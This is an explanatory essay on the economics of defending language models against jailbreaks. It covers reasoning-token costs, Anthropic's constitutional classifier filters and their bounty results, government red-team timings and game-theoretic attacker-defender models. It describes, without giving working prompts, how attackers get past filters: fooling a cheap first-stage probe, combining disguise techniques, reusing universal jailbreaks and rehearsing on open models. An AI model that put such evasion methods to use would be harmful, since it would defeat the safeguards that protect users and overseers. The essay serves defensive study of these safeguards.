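An exchange rate compares the effort behind an attack with the computation behind an answer. But a company has to spend computation on defending every answer its model gives, and nearly all of those answers go to people who aren't attacking it. A defence with a favourable exchange rate per query can therefore still use more computation in total than it is worth.

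### Two billion tokens against 34 attempts

Suppose a service answers a million requests a day, using 5,000 tokens of reasoning for each. The company adds 2,000 reasoning tokens to every answer, which halves an attacker's chance of success per attempt from 2% to 1%. As in the earlier example, the attacker now needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success instead of 35. The number of attempts roughly doubles for 40% more reasoning, which is a slope of about 2 on a log-log scale.

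In total, though, the company now generates two billion extra tokens a day, while the attacker makes 34 extra attempts. If a million tokens cost $10, the company pays an extra $20,000 a day. If each attempt costs ten cents, the attacker pays an extra $3.40. Attackers' total extra costs would match the company's only if almost 6,000 people attacked the service every day.

The company may accept spending more than attackers do if the spending prevents enough harm. The extra reasoning cuts the success rate of an attacker who gives up after 35 attempts from 51% to 30%. With ten such attackers a day, it prevents about two successes daily, at roughly $9,500 each. That is a lot to pay to prevent a rude reply but very little to prevent help with a weapon. Longer reasoning may also improve ordinary answers, in which case the company might have paid for it anyway.

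### Changing the terms

Whether the extra reasoning is worth its cost depends on how the company uses it, who pays for it, and what happens after an attempt fails or succeeds. Each row of the table changes one assumption in the example.

| Change | Defender's extra tokens per day | What the attacker needs for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 billion | 69 attempts instead of 35 |
| Extra reasoning only on the riskiest 5% of requests | 100 million | 69 attempts, if the 5% includes every attack |
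| Attacker pays for the reasoning it triggers | 2 billion | $4.83 in token fees instead of $1.75 |
| Provider closes an account after five failures | 2 billion | 14 accounts instead of 7 |
| One success works 1,000 times | 2 billion | 0.069 attempts per use instead of 0.035 |

Limiting the extra reasoning to risky requests saves the most, but it requires a check to identify them. If the check misses a random 10% of attacks, the attacker has an average chance of 1.1% and needs 63 attempts, so the company loses little. An attacker who learns which attacks the check misses can send only those, and again needs only 35 attempts.

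Charging the attacker for tokens raises the slope from 2 to 3, because the attacker needs twice as many attempts and each one costs 1.4 times as much. The total is still under $5. Charging does nothing against prompt injection, because the victim's own request triggers the reasoning. In a slowdown attack, the extra tokens are the attacker's goal.

Closing accounts can matter much more. If a new account costs $20 to set up, the attacker's bill rises from $140 to $280, while the provider needs little extra computation. But the provider has to detect the failed attempts, and it will sometimes lock out innocent customers. An attacker can also practise on an open model and send only the most promising attempts.

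Reuse helps the attacker most. Once an attack works on a thousand requests, the company's two billion tokens a day have added only 0.034 attempts per use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a rating system for jailbreaks that accounts for reuse. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades a jailbreak's scope and ease of deployment as well as what the attacker gains.

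### Filters that read every exchange

Anthropic's main defence against reusable jailbreaks is a set of filters around the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters, both language models that Anthropic trained on examples other models wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the output as the model writes it and can stop the reply at any token.

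The paper reports tests of two versions, and its best-known results come from different versions. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. One report seemed to succeed, but a software error had let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the filter flagged a reply.

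That prototype refused far too many harmless requests for ordinary use. In automated tests on jailbreaks held out from its training, a later, more practical version refused over 95%, compared with 14% without the filters. It increased the computation for running the model by 23.7% and refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points.

In the example service, the filters' 23.7% overhead is equivalent to about 1.2 billion tokens a day, somewhat less than the longer reasoning uses. The filters would also refuse 3,800 more requests a day, though some of those may deserve refusal. If every unrefused attempt succeeds, an attacker would need at least 38 independent attempts to reach the 86% success rate that a single attempt had without the filters. That gives a slope of about 17, far above any measured for reasoning. But those jailbreaks weren't adapted to the filters, and there is no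 reason to expect a second pair of filters to multiply the required attempts by 38 again.

### A cheap check before a costly one

The successor, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, spends most of its computation on suspicious exchanges. Its first check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on internal activity the model already produces. The researchers estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate filter with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

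If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The average cost of checking a request is

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the first and second checks and f is the share of requests that reach the second. An earlier version used a small classifier as its first check, at about a third of the cost of the second, and sent on 10% of requests. Its average cost was therefore about 0.43 × c₂, with more than three quarters of that going to the first check. The probe costs almost nothing and sends on 5.5%, so the average falls to about 0.055 × c₂, an eighth as much.

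The table compares the four systems that human attackers tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computation, relative to the older filters | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real users' requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters, one for input and one for output | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
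| One classifier that reads input and output together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the older filters' computation, not of the model's. If the older filters still added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, the new system would add about 0.8%. In the example, that is equivalent to about 40 million tokens a day instead of two billion. Of the million daily requests, the system would send 55,000 to the second check and refuse 500. Those 500 include any that really were harmful.

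The new system refused 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.073% for the older filters that Cunningham and colleagues retested. This improvement is smaller than the one in their own comparison, which uses the 0.38% reported in 2025. The two intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the new one.

The gain in security is also uncertain, because it depends on a single vulnerability found in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Bounty hunters can also miss vulnerabilities. They found no attack that got the system with two classifiers to answer all eight questions in detail, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. All of these results come from Anthropic, which built the filters and ran the tests.

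Filters can also make a successful attack less useful, because evading them may worsen the model's answers. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two methods of evading the older filters to ordinary science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other. The gap between those two scores suggests that someone could find a method that reduces accuracy less.

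The main weakness of a two-step system is that an attack that fools the first check never reaches the second. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a related limit on prompt filters in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are cryptographic puzzles that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. If they do, then for some models, certain harmful prompts can't be distinguished from harmless ones by any filter that runs much faster than the model. They concede that the model in their proof may be contrived. Their result also applies to filters without full access to the model's internals, whereas Anthropic's probe reads those internals and so can use computation the model has already done.

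### From ten minutes to seven hours

Outside experts have measured the attacker's effort in working time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. Experts at the institute, a government body that tests models, looked for universal jailbreaks that would produce help with biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

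The ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour attack required the experts to invent a new jailbreak. The institute links such progress to several changes at AI companies: safety training such as OpenAI's deliberative alignment, real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and more work on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. It doesn't say how much computation each change took, so we can't calculate from the factor of 40 how much defender compute it takes to slow an attacker by a given amount.

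Protection was much weaker outside the areas where companies had concentrated their efforts. Davies, of the same institute, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Someone who downloads a model can turn off any monitoring around it.

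The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Seven hours is little time to spend on an attack that then works on most requests in its domain, but the experts expected a novice to need far longer.

More recently, before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks that were "often developed within hours" (Kahn, 2026, *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities*). Its researchers had privileged access that probably saved them time, so these times aren't directly comparable with the seven hours. OpenAI said it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

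### When does an attacker give up?

A rational attacker keeps trying as long as the chance of success per attempt, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds the cost of an attempt. If an attempt costs ten cents and has a 2% chance of success, it is worth making when success is worth more than $5. Halving the chance raises that threshold to $10, so the two billion extra tokens a day deter only people who value success at between $5 and $10. Closing $20 accounts after five failures adds $4 to the cost of each attempt. The closures alone deter everyone who values success at less than $205, and the extra tokens then deter only those who value it at between $205 and $410.

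Economic models published in 2026 extend this reasoning to a defender that can find and repair weaknesses. Their parameters are illustrative and don't come from data on real attacks, so the models can show which changes matter and in which direction, but not how much a company should spend.

In Majumdar and Chavan (2026), *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, the defender chooses its level of protection first, and the attacker sees it before deciding how hard to search. Both then race to find the same weakness. If the attacker wins, it profits until the defender repairs the damage. Its expected profit is

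(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

Here a is the attacker's effort, r is the rate at which the attacker finds weaknesses per unit of effort, and c is the cost per unit of effort. The attacker earns v for each unit of time the attack works. The defender finds weaknesses at rate m and repairs successful attacks at rate μ, so a successful attack lasts 1/μ on average.

The first small amount of effort earns vr/(mμ) per unit and costs c, and further effort earns less. The attacker therefore does nothing if

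m × μ ≥ vr/c

The defender can reach this threshold by finding weaknesses faster, repairing them faster, or both. Longer reasoning would presumably lower r, though the model doesn't include it. Halving r would halve the threshold, which would deter attacks as much as doubling the speed of repair. Repair also limits how often anyone can reuse an attack.

With Majumdar and Chavan's illustrative values, the threshold is 4, and the attacker succeeds half the time when the defender starts with both rates at 1. Raising the discovery rate to 2 cuts the attacker's success rate to 29%, raising it to 3 cuts it to 13%, and raising it to 4 deters the attacker completely. Each increase helps a little less than the one before, and raising the rate to 5 would add nothing.

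Full deterrence may cost more than it saves. If the defender loses 8 for each unit of time an attack lasts and can't change its repair speed, it should invest in full deterrence only if each unit of discovery costs 1 or less. Between 1 and 2, it should invest in some protection and accept that attacks will continue. At 2 or more, it should invest in none. Having the option to invest in faster repair as well can lower the cost of deterrence. In one of the paper's examples, deterrence costs 2.58 with both options and 3.40 with discovery alone.

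The number of testing rounds a defender needs also depends on how many attacks each repair blocks. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks, and the defender comes across one at random in each round. If each repair blocks only the attack that prompted it, fixing them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair blocks a whole family, it takes about 29. A security executive quoted by Kahn made a similar point about GPT-5.6, saying that patching the jailbreaks the institute found doesn't block the whole category.

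### Why more defence can buy less

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, offers a different reason for diminishing returns, in a model of cybersecurity in general. Suppose a breach has an even chance when neither side has invested in AI. If the attacker still doesn't invest, the chance of a breach is

1/(2 + x)

where x is the defender's effective investment. The chance falls from 50% to 33% with the first unit, to 25% with the second and to 20% with the third.

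The attacker can also spend on ways around the defence, which makes each unit of defence less effective. The attacker gains more from doing this as the defence grows. In Bono's model, attackers may therefore respond to a stronger defence by spending more at first, and less only once it makes attacks unprofitable. Their spending on AI can fall to zero if the defence is hard to get around, but both sides keep spending heavily if it is easy.

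A defender may also have to split its attention among many entry points. An AI company, for example, might have one team watching a chat window, a browser agent and a coding tool. If the team divides its attention equally among ten entry points, and what it learns from an attack on one doesn't help it defend the others, the attacker's initial advantage is ten times what it would be with one entry point. If each entry point gets half the benefit of what the team learns at the others, the factor falls to 1.8. If each gets the full benefit, the factor is 1, so the number of entry points doesn't matter.

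The same dilution can happen with styles of attack. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who disguises a request by combining techniques, and a defender with a fixed budget. Twenty techniques give 20 single disguises, 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. If a defender protecting against one kind of request can fully cover ten disguises, or partly cover more, the attacker succeeds 50% of the time with single techniques, 95% with pairs and 99% with sets of three. This is a worst case, because it assumes that learning to recognise one disguise never helps with another. Complicated disguises may also make the model's answer worse, as the science scores under Anthropic's filters suggest.

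Attackers can also go elsewhere. Bono argues that companies may spend too much on protecting themselves, since this partly redirects attacks to others, and too little on sharing what they learn about attacks, since everyone benefits from that. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to pay to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. Someone who wants dangerous information from any capable model can switch to whichever is cheapest to break. Someone who wants to steal data from a particular company's agent can't switch, so that company keeps more of the benefit of its own defence.
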